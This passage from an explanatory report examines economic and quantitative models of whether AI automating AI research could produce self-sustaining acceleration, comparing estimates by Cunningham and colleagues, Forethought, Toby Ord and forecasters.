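or about 9%, well below the threshold. The product of the three elasticities is then 0.56. Even this would be important feedback. An initial gain of 1% in efficiency would eventually lead to another 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Progress would be faster than without the feedback, but it wouldn't keep accelerating by itself.

The next table shows how the product changes with the returns to research (r) and the growth in effort. An r of 0.5 applies if half the growth in efficiency came from using existing methods at larger scale. An r of 2.1 follows from Ho's best guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year.

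| Growth in research effort over 16 index points | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 2 times | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8 times | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.77 |

The top two rows are probably the most realistic, because a fourfold gain in staff output raises total research effort only 1.5 to 2 times if experiment compute stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With an r of 1, effort would have had to rise almost 12-fold to reach the threshold.

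With an r of 2.1, a little over threefold would be enough, so it matters whether efficiency grows tenfold a year. We can't tell from Epoch AI's index without data on training compute. If efficiency triples each year and training compute continues its long-run growth of four- to fivefold a year, the index should rise 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the 14 to 16 that Epoch AI measures. But if training compute stayed flat and efficiency grew tenfold, the index would rise 15 points, which also fits the measurements. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024.

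They call the calibration very rough and say there is almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability. The 9% is an average over a period in which agents improved enormously. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points added 17%, which is above the threshold. Spending on running agents has also grown quickly, so research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would put r below 1 unless efficiency is also growing faster.

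Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the response of effort. Earlier work on trading training compute for running compute implies that one index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more copies of the model. If a company divides its budget cost-effectively, the value of extra copies depends on the share of research spending that goes on running agents. The response would reach the 15% threshold only if this share were at least half, and possibly all, of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues think companies still spend little on running agents compared with staff and experiments. This supports their conclusion that the loop is currently too weak, although the estimate of what an index point is worth uses data from 2023.

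Even if the condition were met, progress might speed up only on some kinds of task. Agents could become much better at optimising algorithms, and at other work that a program can check, without improving as quickly at work that is harder to check. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve faster, while the wider economic effects of AI lagged behind.

### Revenue and the supply of chips

So far the loop has included only software. But better models also bring in money, which companies can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic feedback using a framework that Tom Davidson and others published in April 2026. Progress becomes self-sustaining in this wider sense if

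software loop + revenue spent on training + revenue spent on research compute > 1

The new terms depend on y, the proportional increase in a company's budget for each index point. If two thirds of research spending goes on compute and the effect of data is ignored, the figures above give

0.56 + 6.5y + 4.3y > 1

y > 0.04

The budget therefore has to grow by about 4% per point. If research effort had only doubled over the 16 points, the software term would fall to 0.28 and the budget would have to grow by about 7% per point. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the index has risen by about 15 points a year, so revenue has also grown by about 7% per point. The wider loop could be near its threshold even though the software loop is well below it.

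This calculation is generous. Some of the revenue growth would have happened without better models, as more people tried the existing ones. Investors also still finance much of the companies' spending. If every company tried to buy more chips at once, prices would rise. The wider loop is also slower, since companies have to build data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects.

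### Starting from full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models only the period after AI can do all AI research. Each researcher has 30 AI copies thinking 30 times as fast, so labour rises 900-fold, as in Forethought's earlier interviews. But here the company's compute stays fixed, and nobody slows the research down to check that it is safe or to understand the results. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 suggest that a real company might well slow down for these reasons.

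Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different assumptions. In 57% of them, the company made at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten. A year of progress here means the amount AI improved in a typical recent year from better software and more compute combined. They assume each contributed half, so three years of progress with fixed compute takes six years' worth of software improvements. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

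Most of this comes from the jump at the start. Davidson and Houlden estimate it partly with a Cobb–Douglas function that gives labour and compute equal weight. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less, because they duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden represent this duplication with an exponent of 0.6, so the extra copies multiply the pace by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Together, the two effects multiply the pace by 15. If the company ran 900 copies at human speed instead, the pace would rise less than eightfold.

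The simulations use a lower median speed-up of eight, partly because weaker agents may already have made the easiest improvements. Software accounts for half of recent progress, so if it improves eight times as fast, one year brings four years of progress at the recent rate, even if software never speeds up further.

Afterwards, feedback changes the pace only gradually. The time for each doubling of software is

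next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p is 0.3, the combined exponent for parallel researchers, and r is 1.2. Both are medians, and this r already allows for fixed compute. Each doubling then takes about 97% as long as the last. The simulations also lower r as software approaches the best that is physically possible, so at the median progress speeds up for a while and then slows down.

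To make ten years of progress in one, the company needs a higher r and a lot of room for improvement. Forethought assumes that training could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limit. The authors start from estimates that a person learns with about 10^24 operations in a lifetime and that training the first AI that can replace researchers takes perhaps 10^28. They then guess how far AI could surpass the brain. They admit that this is the most uncertain part of the model.

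Forethought's r of 1.2 corresponds to Cunningham and colleagues' product of 0.56, so Forethought's median case is just above the threshold and theirs is well below it. Forethought's figure is higher because each 1% of extra research effort eventually improves software by 2.4% in its model, compared with 1% for Cunningham and colleagues. This is partly because Forethought counts gains in capability and post-training as additional software. Surprisingly, full automation doesn't make the feedback from software to research effort stronger. In Forethought's model, doubling software doubles AI labour, which raises research effort by 41% when compute is fixed. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling efficiency raises effort by 48%, although that relies on the generous fourfold estimate.

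Forethought's result also depends on labour being able to replace compute fairly easily. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, as economists have estimated for manufacturing, the same 900-fold increase in labour raises the pace of software progress about 4.3-fold instead of 15-fold. Even with equally capable agents, that would give only about two years of progress in the first year, less than the headline threefold speed-up.

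### Capability and efficiency together

Neither calculation separates how many research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats these as requirements that cannot replace each other. If AI gets more efficient but can't take over new tasks, the remaining human work limits the pace of research. If it takes over more tasks but gets no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Similarly, in Jones's table, improving only one of the two never raises the pace more than 2.25-fold.

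For a self-sustaining acceleration, both must improve quickly enough relative to research effort. The condition on efficiency is the familiar one that r must exceed 1. The paper estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and research labour 2.4-fold, which gives

r = ln 2.5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.07

after using unrounded growth rates. If effort tripled every year instead, r would be 0.84 and the condition would fail.

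The condition on capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. The paper assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Given the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives capability a return of 3.45, well above the required 1. But both estimates are very uncertain, and both conditions hold in only 49% of simulations. According to the paper, this is not the probability of an acceleration, because the simulations only reflect the range of published estimates.

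The capability estimate is probably too high. The time horizons of Anthropic's models doubled three times in about a year. By the paper's method, three doublings would have automated over 90% of the work that remained at the start, yet Anthropic rated none of its research as fully automated in August 2026. Most of METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. If capability is growing more slowly than the paper estimates, the 49% share of simulations is too optimistic even under the paper's own model.

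The paper is more useful for showing which input it would help most to measure. Knowing the true growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Acceleration never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

### The time each cycle takes

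These models assume that every gain feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy an AI model before that model can help build the next one. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that it limits how explosive progress can become.

If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen by any given date, so capability can't become infinite in finite time as it does in some of the equations. For that to happen, cycle times must shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a limited period. For example, if the first cycle takes three months and each later cycle is 10% shorter than the one before, the total never exceeds 30 months, however many cycles there are.

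Real cycles will probably reach a minimum long before that. Suppose each cycle improves AI by 50% and the minimum is one month. At three months per cycle, AI improves about fivefold a year. After around 20 months, cycles reach the one-month minimum, and AI then improves about 130-fold a year. Progress therefore accelerates for a while and then settles at a much faster steady rate, until it approaches some limit on capability itself. Ord considers this pattern quite plausible.

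The minimum time for a cycle of improvement depends on which part of AI the agents improve. They can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but pretraining takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. Fast cycles are likely to stop producing improvements unless the slower parts also change, so agents that rewrite their own tools every minute may still have to wait for the next training run.

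Ord also doubts that measurements over a short period can show whether an explosion is coming. The product of Cunningham and colleagues' elasticities might be above 1 now and fall below it later, or the reverse, and their own idea of a growth spurt allows for this. Ord suggests that companies report how long their pretraining and post-training cycles take, which would show whether the process is getting faster. Even without an explosion, a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of normal progress every year.

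### Forecasts of acceleration

In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. Effective compute combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, was 8%.

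Forethought assumes that effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year, so three years of progress in one year would mean a thousandfold increase. Davidson and Houlden give this a probability of roughly 60%, assuming that AI can already do all AI research. The forecasts, which do not assume this, are much lower, at 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. If progress could triple only after full automation, and then had a 57% chance of doing so, the experts' forecast would imply a 35% chance of full automation early enough, and the superforecasters' forecast would imply 14%.

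In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that AI could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. Multiplying this by Forethought's 57% gives a 34% chance of a tripling, though not necessarily by 2029. Clark and METR's forecasters may therefore disagree mostly about when full automation will arrive, not about what would happen next. Clark had nine more months of evidence than the forecasters, including a large increase in what agents could do, but his company has a commercial interest in the success of this research.

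A tripling is also a high threshold. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold, which would fall well short of a tripling even if the whole industry had sped up as much. A respondent to METR's survey could correctly predict that agents will nearly double the pace of progress and still give a low probability.
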